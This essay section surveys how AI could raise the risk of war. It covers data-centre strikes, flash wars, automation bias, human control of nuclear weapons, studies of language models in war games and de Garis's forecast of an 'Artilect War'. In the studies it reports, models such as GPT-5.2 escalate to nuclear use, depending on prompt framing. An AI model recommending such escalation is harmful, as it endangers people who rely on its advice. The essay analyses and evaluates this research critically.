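Simulation games are another way to study these choices. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players represent governments and AI companies in a race between the United States and China. People who had run 43 games over four years found that racing destabilised the simulated world, and that players often made international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was also critical in the games, which is consistent with the view that states would resort to hacking and theft long before bombing. These findings come from the organisers' experience rather than a controlled experiment, and players who bomb a data centre in a game do not risk retaliation against their own cities.

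In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The strikes resembled a case that Mueller had described the year before, in which a country attacks AI-related targets to put pressure on an enemy or weaken its economy during a war about something else, such as Taiwan. They were not an example of MAIM, because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from reaching superintelligence. They showed that a state would treat commercial data centres as military targets, but Iran was already at war when it made that decision.

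In September 2026 *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, led to news stories about the possibility of attacking Chinese data centres. The report recommends a rehearsal in which officials would work out when and how America might keep China from building AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI, but its list of recommendations does not include bombing.

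Press accounts were more dramatic, and Wilkins (2026) put the possibility of strikes in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极* ("Extremely reckless", 2026) relays a South China Morning Post story in Chinese. It says Stokes told an online event on 3 September that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. It also says his report lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including strikes on data centres.

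A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes the report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, omits that warning. It presents strikes as the think tank's proposal, though the report studied them as an option and warned that they could start a war.

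William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, told the press that a strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what China might later do with them. His criticism applies to any preventive attack, since it punishes a country for something it has not yet done. Stokes acknowledged a practical problem: American intelligence agencies had for decades not been organised to obtain technological secrets by spying. They would therefore struggle to tell a president how close China was to AGI, which is the estimate that matters most in the attack test. The headlines also gave Chinese officials a new reason to hide and protect their data centres, whether or not Washington was seriously considering an attack.

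## How AI could turn a crisis into an unwanted war

Two governments can stumble into a war that neither wants, and AI could make that more likely long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to put AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems, hoping to process information faster than their opponents. They could also make mistakes faster and have less time to correct them.

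### Less time and too much trust

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could take half as long. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, decide whether the warning is real and reach the president, who has to choose a response.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, although the computer had rated it as highly reliable. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

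AI could give an officer in Petrov's position more time. If computers confirmed or dismissed a warning in three minutes instead of eight, leaders would gain five minutes to think. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists better warning among the benefits of AI, but also predicts faster decisions and a greater risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. Leaders keep the extra minutes only if neither side uses its new speed to act sooner. Speed creates a security dilemma, as weapons do, because a government whose rival can plan and launch an attack in ten minutes has a strong reason to be able to respond as quickly, even if it would prefer a slower pace.

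Hurried people also tend to accept a computer's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The software had classified the British plane as an incoming missile, and the crews had learned in training to trust the software. Kimball fears that leaders will face the same problem when AI gives them a short list of military options that leaves out the most promising way to end the crisis.

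A small loss of judgment can matter a great deal if a crisis produces several false alarms. Suppose there are five, and officers with enough time have a 99 per cent chance of recognizing each one as false. The chance that they act on at least one is about 5 per cent. If haste or misplaced trust cuts their chance of recognizing each false alarm to 90 per cent, the chance that they act on at least one rises to 41 per cent.

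Leaders can also misjudge how strong they are. In the earlier example, two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If each believes that its AI gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 75 − 20 = 55 from war, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. Since outsiders cannot count AI as they count missiles, both sides could make this mistake and not discover it until they fought.

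### Flash wars

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) popularized the idea of a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems react to each other so quickly that fighting spreads before people can stop it. The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast.

According to the American regulators who investigated the crash, it began when an investment firm used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its rate of selling on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. At one point, these high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more. The exchange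 then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

A military version might start with an automated air-defence system that tracks an approaching drone with its radar. The drone's software treats the radar signal as a threat and jams it, the air-defence system treats the jamming as the start of an attack, and the exchange escalates. This could happen even if every program worked as its designers intended, because neither side can test its software against the other's secret software beforehand.

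Whether such an exchange grows depends on how forcefully each side responds. If each responds with 0.8 times the force of the other's last move, ten responses reduce the force to about a tenth of its starting level, however quickly they come. If each responds with 1.2 times the force, ten responses multiply it by about six. Speed determines how long diplomats have to intervene. Ten responses take ten days at one a day, but less than two minutes at one every ten seconds. A cautious side can also offset an aggressive one. If one responds with 1.5 times the force and the other with 0.6, the exchange dies down because 1.5 × 0.6 is less than 1.

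The analogy with markets fails in several ways, some of which make war look more dangerous. A stock exchange can halt trading and later cancel the worst trades, as American exchanges did with more than 20,000 in 2010. Nobody can halt a war in this way, even for five seconds, and deaths cannot be reversed. Bargain hunters who buy when prices fall also help to end a crash, but a growing war may draw in allies who make it larger.

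Other differences are reassuring. Investors let their programs trade without approval, but governments have kept the authority to start a major attack for themselves. Armies and fleets also take hours or days to move. A flash war is therefore most plausible where both sides have automated systems close together and ready to act, as in cyberspace, air defence or a sea crowded with drones. It could kill people and create a crisis within minutes, but it would become a nuclear war only if leaders then decided to escalate.

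Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks", similar to the exchange's halt. Command systems would block any AI-enabled action that could lead to nuclear escalation. Designers would have to know in advance which actions those were, but an attack on a radar station, for example, might look routine to one side and like preparation for a nuclear strike to the other.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have tried to find out how AI would behave in a crisis by having language models play war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and his colleagues, is the best-known early example. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented states for 14 days. The states could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running ten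 simulations for each combination.

All five models escalated, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The escalation score also counted a nuclear strike much more heavily than a peaceful gesture, so a few violent turns could raise the average. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues point out in their policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback. Companies train nearly all their public models this way, and the five models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

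The Rivera experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*). Each team advised the American president during a confrontation between a US aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, an American AI weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times in each version of the experiment.

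The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation and protecting American lives and ships, than when it listed none. Describing every adviser as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to any of the models.

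The researchers told some of the human teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, but found no effect on how the teams wanted to use it. With only 48 teams, they could have missed a modest effect. Even so, experts who hardly take a weapon's accuracy into account are a weak safeguard against trusting it too much.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled on the Cold War rivals. In each of 329 turns, both leaders announced what they would do and then secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and no model chose any of the eight concessions.

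The rules help to explain these results. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A concession therefore usually lost territory. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory until either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. The models never saw the numbers behind these rules, but they could see the territory change hands. In one scenario, they were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy attacked.

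The 95 per cent figure is probably a little too high as well. It includes every action above a certain point on Payne's scale, two of which are threats. Payne mentions three strategic threats in games where nobody had yet crossed the nuclear threshold.

The games are more informative about accidents. Whenever a leader chose an action at the nuclear end of the scale, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and only that leader would know it was a mistake. Two of the three all-out wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a smaller nuclear campaign in one and a final warning in the other. At a 10 per cent risk per action, ten such actions bring a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident, so a strategy of careful nuclear threats is much harder to control than it looks.

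Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a simpler test that favoured launching even more strongly. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt told them to win, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each of three scenarios 30 times in each of four languages. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run. When the country it advised was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the same English prompt, telling it to write out its reasoning in English raised its launch rate to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent.

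The largest study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Half of the 151 scenarios dealt with escalation, and the models advised real states, with no scoring system to reward a win. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

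GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results:

| Test | Conditions | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state, no points for winning | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Escalation gains territory | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Same rules, but the side that is behind when time runs out loses | 100% of games |
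| Touchent, in English | Told to win, with no possible retaliation | 100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, and Payne's figures include some threats. Payne's deadline games also used different scenarios, some about national survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, no single number describes how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons, because the result depends so much on what the model is asked.

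This is a problem for governments that want AI advice in a crisis, because an official who adds a deadline to the prompt may change the recommendation without realizing it. Even the same prompt can produce different advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and for 24 per cent of the escalation prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not see this variation. Even a small chance of a nuclear recommendation can add up over a long crisis. If a model recommends nuclear use 1 per cent of the time, and each consultation is independent, there is a 39 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in 50 consultations.

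None of these experiments tested the newest models of December 2026 or measured whether real leaders would follow the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the 22 per cent threat rate may be higher or lower than that of human advisers.

### Whether AGI would make crises clearer

Sarah Kreps argues for developing AGI faster because she considers the period before it arrives dangerous, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how much progress their rivals have made. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, she compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

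She also expects AGI to help leaders understand each other. It could simulate a blockade or sanctions, and warn a president that the other side would see a defensive move as preparation for an attack. Rival governments could build their own simulators but agree on common methods for testing them and presenting the results. If the forecasts were similar, the governments would have a shared basis for negotiation.

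The argument depends on how much risk the faster pace would add. If the murky period lasts 20 years and each year brings a 1 per cent chance of war, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Cutting the period to five years reduces the total to about 5 per cent if the annual risk stays the same. But if racing raises the annual risk above about 4 per cent, the shorter period is more dangerous. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety. He also expected AI to do almost all computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage is right about the timing, the murky period will be short anyway, so hurrying would gain little.

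Kreps assumes that outsiders will be able to see a moderate amount of progress through published test results, the size of data centres and companies' descriptions of their models. The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 support this assumption, but OpenAI's included an unreleased model that rivals could not examine. Outsiders can also learn little about military use from test scores and data centres. A foreign government may know how well a model does mathematics but not whether a navy has connected the model to its sonar. A better algorithm can also make a data centre far more powerful without changing how it looks from a satellite.

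She recognizes that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and suggests that governments could take small steps, such as tracking chips and electricity use. This might work for ordinary AI progress, but it is less likely to work close to a decisive breakthrough, when secrecy would be most valuable.

Knowing more about a rival does not always calm a crisis either. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge of each team's capabilities usually made disaster more likely. In Payne's experiment, two copies of Claude rated each other's statements as highly credible but crossed the nuclear threshold by the fourth turn, because each treated the other's threats as real and tried to outdo them. Gemini also failed to foresee a devastating attack by GPT-5.2, whose record of restraint it had twice cited shortly before. These models fall well short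 of the AGI that Kreps has in mind, but even if forecasting improved, a state that gains from bluffing would still try to deceive both its rival's president and the AI making the forecasts.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Most writing on AI and war starts with a confrontation between the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that begin elsewhere. It cites a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946.

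Their first model multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. They do not estimate the result, but an invented example shows how changes multiply. Suppose five wars begin each year, 20 per cent draw in great powers on opposing sides, 10 per cent of those create serious pressure to escalate, and diplomacy fails in 5 per cent of those. The expected rate is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one great-power war every 200 years. If AI raises the three percentages to 30, 15 and 10, none of them more than doubles, but the rate becomes four and a half times as high, at 0.0225, or one war every 44 years.

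AI could affect each of these stages. During the Cold War, a great power that armed one side in a local war could deny responsibility for what its ally did and had hours to decide how to respond. If a great power supplied autonomous weapons, perhaps with its own software choosing the targets, it would find denial harder and have less time to respond. Kempkey and colleagues say this could happen in Sudan, in the South China Sea, or between India and Pakistan.

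They give the Cold War rate of escalation from proxy war to great-power war as zero, and attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. A rate of zero would not prove much, because if there were 50 proxy wars and none escalated, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The figure also depends on who counts as a great power. In Korea, a war between two small states drew in the United States and then China, whose armies fought each other for more than two years. If China counts as a great power in 1950, the Korean War is a clear example of such escalation.

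Their second model deals with slower effects. Many small wars can spread false information, break up alliances and make great powers more suspicious, so that crises between them become more frequent or harder to settle. Wars also test new weapons. When an AI-guided drone works well in one war, other armed forces want it, and their rivals want a defence against it. Kempkey and colleagues think this will probably speed up military competition, but that its effect on great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

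They conclude that more small wars would probably make great-power war more likely as AI advances. But they judge only the direction of each change, not its size, and they assume that advanced AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups. AI could also help diplomats manage these crises. The case for studying small wars is therefore stronger than the case for any claim about their share of the total risk.

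### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no such statement by the other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, though it does not specify that a machine would give the order.

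The seven have made different promises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision, and the United States repeated this in substance in May 2026. The joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as does India's statement of February 2026. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", a phrase that Russia does not want in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition.

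A promise to keep humans in charge of the launch decision would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it would still allow AI to judge whether an attack was under way, estimate the enemy's intentions and write the list of responses. Most of the dangers in this route to war arise at those earlier stages. Having a person in the loop helped in 1983 because Petrov was willing to doubt the computer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests using AI to strengthen human oversight, and identifies benefits in lower-risk work such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

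Kimball calls the human-control principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and have no way to hold one another to it. He wants regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits, and he wants countries to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Giving up those plans would help even if the AI worked badly, because a government that can safely wait an hour has time to discover a false alarm. But a government that fears losing its missiles in that hour would find this proposal the hardest to accept.

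Rules for other autonomous weapons are less advanced. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Until at least late 2028, each country will largely decide for itself how much autonomy to give the drones, ships and air defences most likely to encounter a rival's machines in a crisis.

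## A war among humans over whether to build superintelligence

People might also go to war over whether to build superintelligence. Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, has predicted such a war since 1989. He spent his career trying to build "artificial brains" in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, and he feared that work like his would lead to billions of deaths. The two sides in his war are people who disagree about whether humans should remain the dominant species, rather than countries competing for an advantage.

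De Garis introduced the idea in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in 1989. "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect far above the human level. He expanded the essay into a book, which he published in 2005. An earlier version of the book survives as *The Artilect War* (2001). His short 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, sets out the argument step by step.

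### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

Cosmists want to build artilects. They compare a human life of 80 years with a universe that is billions of years old, and find human concerns trivial. De Garis has them argue that artilects would be worth having because they could explore and reshape the universe, and because building them would give scientists a religion of their own. The other arguments he gives them explain only why artilects would be hard to stop, because people are curious by nature and industry and armies will come to depend on smart machines.

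The 2001 version of the book supports the Cosmist side with a thought experiment. An alien visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger, which means plants, animals and Beethoven never exist. De Garis thinks this would be a tragedy, and that refusing to build artilects would be the same kind of tragedy. A Terran could reply that bacteria had no hopes or children to lose, and that they survived in enormous numbers after larger creatures arrived.

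Terrans oppose artilects because artilects might decide to exterminate humanity, much as people swat mosquitoes. In the 1990 essay, de Garis argued that programming the machines to be kind could not rule this out. He expected artilects to improve themselves through random experiments, as evolution does, and one of these might remove their sympathy for humans. Companies do not build today's AI this way, but they still cannot guarantee how it will behave, so the Terrans' main worry does not depend on his forecast of how artilects would improve themselves.

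Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains, which is close to what Ray Kurzweil recommends. Some hope this would prevent the conflict, since everybody could become an artilect. De Garis thinks it would worsen it, because people would convert at different speeds and Terrans could not tell a Cyborg from an ordinary person. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he imagines parents adding a computer the size of a grain of sand to a newborn's brain. The computer would do nearly all of the child's thinking, and he considers such a child no longer human.

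De Garis calls himself a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. He wanted humanity to have the chance to stop people like him, but he thought work on artificial brains should continue for another 30 years or so because the early machines would be so useful.

### From household robots to war

In the 2008 paper, the conflict starts with household robots that get smarter every year. Their owners begin to ask how smart the robots will become, and political parties form around the three positions. As the robots approach human intelligence, people assassinate the heads of the companies that make them and burn down factories. The Terrans know they could not defeat a finished artilect, so they have to act before one exists. They seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments, expect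 the attack and have their own weapons ready.

In the 2001 version, some disaster, such as a robot poisoning its owners, leads the United Nations to attempt a ban on machines above a safe level of intelligence. A country whose economy depends on robots, perhaps Japan, might refuse and face an embargo, but de Garis expects every government to adopt the Terran position eventually. A few hundred Cosmists, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, then move to an asteroid. They work on artilects and on weapons such as microscopic machines that destroy human brains. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to annihilate the other.

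De Garis admits that the later steps are speculation, but says the details matter little because many routes lead to a major war. His two versions differ on the important question of which side governments take. In the 2001 version every government ends up Terran, whereas in the 2008 version the American and Chinese defence ministries are Cosmist, because neither can let the other get ahead, and the Terrans need a coup. Both versions still end in the same war, which may mean that the forecast is robust or that de Garis decided on the war first.

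Either route to war also requires AI to improve at a moderate pace, so that machines frighten people for years before they become too powerful to defeat. If machines went from human level to superintelligence within months, there would be no time to form political parties, pass bans or build asteroid colonies. De Garis accepted that this would make the debate irrelevant, but he thought such a fast takeoff was unlikely before about 2050. If progress were very slow and the machines stayed obedient, people might get used to them.

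He called the war almost certain, which is hard to justify for a sequence this long. If the sequence has six steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all six happen is about 12 per cent.

The Terrans would strike first because they think killing a few million Cosmists would save billions of people. If a purge killed 5 million people and removed a risk of extinction for 8 billion, it would save lives on average whenever that risk was above 1 in 1,600. But de Garis expects the Cosmists to fight back. If the resulting war killed 3 billion people, the purge would save lives on average only if it removed a risk of extinction above 37.5 per cent. Terrans who foresaw such a war would therefore have a strong reason to look for another way of stopping the machines, unless they also counted all the future generations that extinction would prevent.

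### Bit rates and intelligence

De Garis claims that artilects could be trillions of trillions of times as capable as people. He estimates that the brain processes at most about 10¹⁶ bits a second, because it has about 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron connects to about 10⁴ others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, the object would process 10³⁹ bits a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰.

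De Garis expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020. A phone with two terabytes of storage holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, roughly one sixty-billionth of his figure. Heat is another obstacle. At room temperature, a computer must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for every bit it erases. Erasing 10⁴⁰ bits a second would release more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. De Garis knew that ordinary circuits would explode at such speeds, so he relied on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, but nobody has made it work on anything like this scale.

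Even if someone built the device, its bit rate would not measure its intelligence. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. It therefore processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, and by de Garis's measure one chip equals one human brain. A data centre with 100,000 of them would equal 100,000 brains, but an AI running there is not 100,000 times as intelligent as a person. The same chips also run much better models now than in 2022, because the software has improved.

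The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) makes a similar point about speed in *Danger Ahead With AI*. He argues that engineers can always increase speed by adding processors, so it is hard to relate speed to any advance in a program's intelligence. He suggests that a superintelligence might instead owe its ability to a very large memory that it could search well. De Garis (2001) had conceded part of this in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, calling speed and size prerequisites for massive intelligence but not the same thing. He expected brain science to explain what else was needed, but the developers of language models got most of their progress from training large networks on enormous amounts of text.

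This criticism only slightly weakens the prediction of war, since people could be terrified of a machine only a little more capable than they are. It weakens the Cosmists' ethical argument more. De Garis expects their leaders to sacrifice a billion lives for one artilect because they consider it worth trillions of trillions of humans. That ratio comes from counting bits, which does not establish how intelligent something is, let alone how much its existence matters.

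### The forecast of billions of deaths

De Garis calls the death toll "gigadeath". In his 2008 paper, he graphs 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extends the trend to the late twenty-first century and arrives at billions of deaths.

The graph's first figure is too low. Historians usually put deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at between 3.5 and 6 million, which makes the later rise less steep. World population has also grown about eightfold since 1800, so a fairer comparison would use the share of people killed. The table below fits a constant rate of growth to different sets of figures and extends it to 2090, when the world may have about 10 billion people. It uses 75 million deaths for the Second World War and 5 million for the Napoleonic Wars, except in the first row, which keeps de Garis's Napoleonic figure of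 1 million.

| Wars | What is measured | Forecast for a major war in 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis's three wars, his figures | Deaths | 6 billion |
| The same three wars, corrected | Deaths | 760 million |
| The same three wars, corrected | Share of world population | 14%, or 1.4 billion |
| One very deadly war from each half-century, 1800–2000 | Share of world population | 0.5%, or 50 million |

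The last row uses the Napoleonic Wars, the Taiping Rebellion in China (about 20 million deaths), the Second World War and the Korean War (about 3 million). Adding one war from after 1945 removes the upward trend. The method gives anything from 50 million to 6 billion depending on which wars go into it, so it is not much use for forecasting.

Researchers who study many more wars have not found the steady rise that de Garis's argument needs. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has become less deadly relative to population. Bear Braumoeller disputed this in *Only the Dead* (2019), finding no general decline in how deadly wars are. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset's study of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be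 a statistically significant change. Wars vary so much in size that a few very large ones can create or hide a trend. If the pattern in Clauset's data continued, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be about 1,300 years, with a very wide margin of error.

Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. This estimate is a better argument for gigadeath than the graph, because it suggests that existing weapons could kill as many people as de Garis predicts. But most of those weapons belong to governments, so a war over artilects could reach that scale only if governments fought it or the Cosmists invented comparable weapons.

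### Audience votes and opinion polls

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked his audiences whether to build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe out humanity. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually between 40 and 60 per cent did. He concluded that such an even split would make the war more bitter.

People who come to a lecture about godlike machines are probably more interested in them than most people are. Polling more audiences of the same kind would not remove this bias. People also risk nothing by raising a hand, so the votes cannot show who would fight. De Garis did not rely on the votes in the book, where he predicted that most people would side with the Terrans once they were afraid.

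Opinion polls support that prediction better than an even split. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. Of these, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent can't be read as the share of Terrans, because it includes people who would welcome a safe superintelligence as well as people who would never accept one.

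The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. It also found that 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. This split looks more like the one in de Garis's book, between a small group of enthusiastic builders and a worried majority, than the one among his audiences. In a democracy, a worried majority has less need of a coup because it can vote for restrictions.

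### Whether the two camps would have armies

Bitter moral disagreements do not usually become wars. Opponents of abortion in the United States believe that it kills hundreds of thousands of children a year, and extremists among them have murdered 11 people since 1993, according to the National Abortion Federation. This terrorism has not led to a war. The dispute over slavery did lead to one. Eleven states left the Union, formed a government and raised armies, and more than 600,000 people died.

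Part of the difference is geography. In 1861 most of the leaders who wanted to keep slavery lived in the same region and controlled its governments, militias and taxes. People who disagree about abortion live in the same towns and serve in the same army. Opinion on superintelligence looks more like opinion on abortion. No American party or region falls entirely on one side. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence.

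James Fearon and David Laitin's *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) gives another reason for doubt. They studied 127 civil wars from 1945 to 1999 and found that poverty and weak government predicted them better than social divisions did. On average, a country with $1,000 less income per person had 41 per cent greater odds of a civil war starting in any year. The countries most likely to build superintelligence are rich or have strong governments, and usually both. But none of the wars was about human extinction, so they may be a poor guide to how people would act if they sincerely believed that everyone was about to die.

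The camps would have armies if whole countries joined them. One government might ban superintelligence while another built it, and the first might attack. That war would be hard to tell apart from a preventive attack by a state afraid of losing power, because the attacker would both oppose superintelligence and fear its rival. A war between states is also the most plausible form of de Garis's war, since it needs no coup, secret society or asteroid.

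Ben Zweibelson, who directs a strategy group at US Space Command, divides today's debate about AGI into three competing "AI tribes". He describes a possible "phantasmal war" that is less like a conventional war and destroys the cohesion of societies. Such a conflict could badly harm a country even if neither side had an army, but it would be unlikely to kill billions of people.

### The Transhumanist Wager

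In Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* (2013), the minority has its own country. The hero, Jethro Knights, believes that people have a duty to overcome death through science. Religious leaders and politicians in America turn against transhumanists, and some of their opponents use violence. Knights uses a billionaire's money to build Transhumania, a floating city where scientists can work without interference. The world's powers attack it, but Transhumania defeats them with superior technology, and Knights takes control of the world.

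The novel's dispute is mainly about whether people may enhance themselves and live indefinitely, so its transhumanists are closer to de Garis's Cyborgs than to his Cosmists. Knights follows a rule that puts his own survival first, whereas a Cosmist accepts that the artilects may kill him. But both writers have to explain how a small group could fight most of the world, and both give that group a remote base and a secret technological lead.

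A real floating city would have to import food, machinery and above all advanced chips, which come from a few factories in countries that could refuse to sell them. A blockade might defeat it without a battle. The novel is more useful for showing how some transhumanists imagined persecution and victory than as evidence about either. Istvan later supported a treaty to halt superintelligence, which would have put him on the opposite side from his hero in any dispute about machines.

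### Critics and the religious reading

Many AI researchers dismissed the subject when de Garis was writing his book. Chris Malcolm's *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000) collected arguments against the idea that superintelligent machines would replace humans as the dominant form of life. He called the idea silly and was surprised that so many educated people took it seriously. Even if he was right and artilects are never built, the two camps could still go to war over them. People have fought over things that did not exist, and a war would require only that both camps believed artilects were close.

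Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, disagreed with de Garis. He thought machines would probably take over, and argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that humans might be unable to stop them. He proposed joining them by becoming a cyborg. In 2002 he had surgeons implant electrodes in a nerve in his arm, and he expected everyone to become a cyborg eventually. De Garis would reply that Terrans would never accept this.

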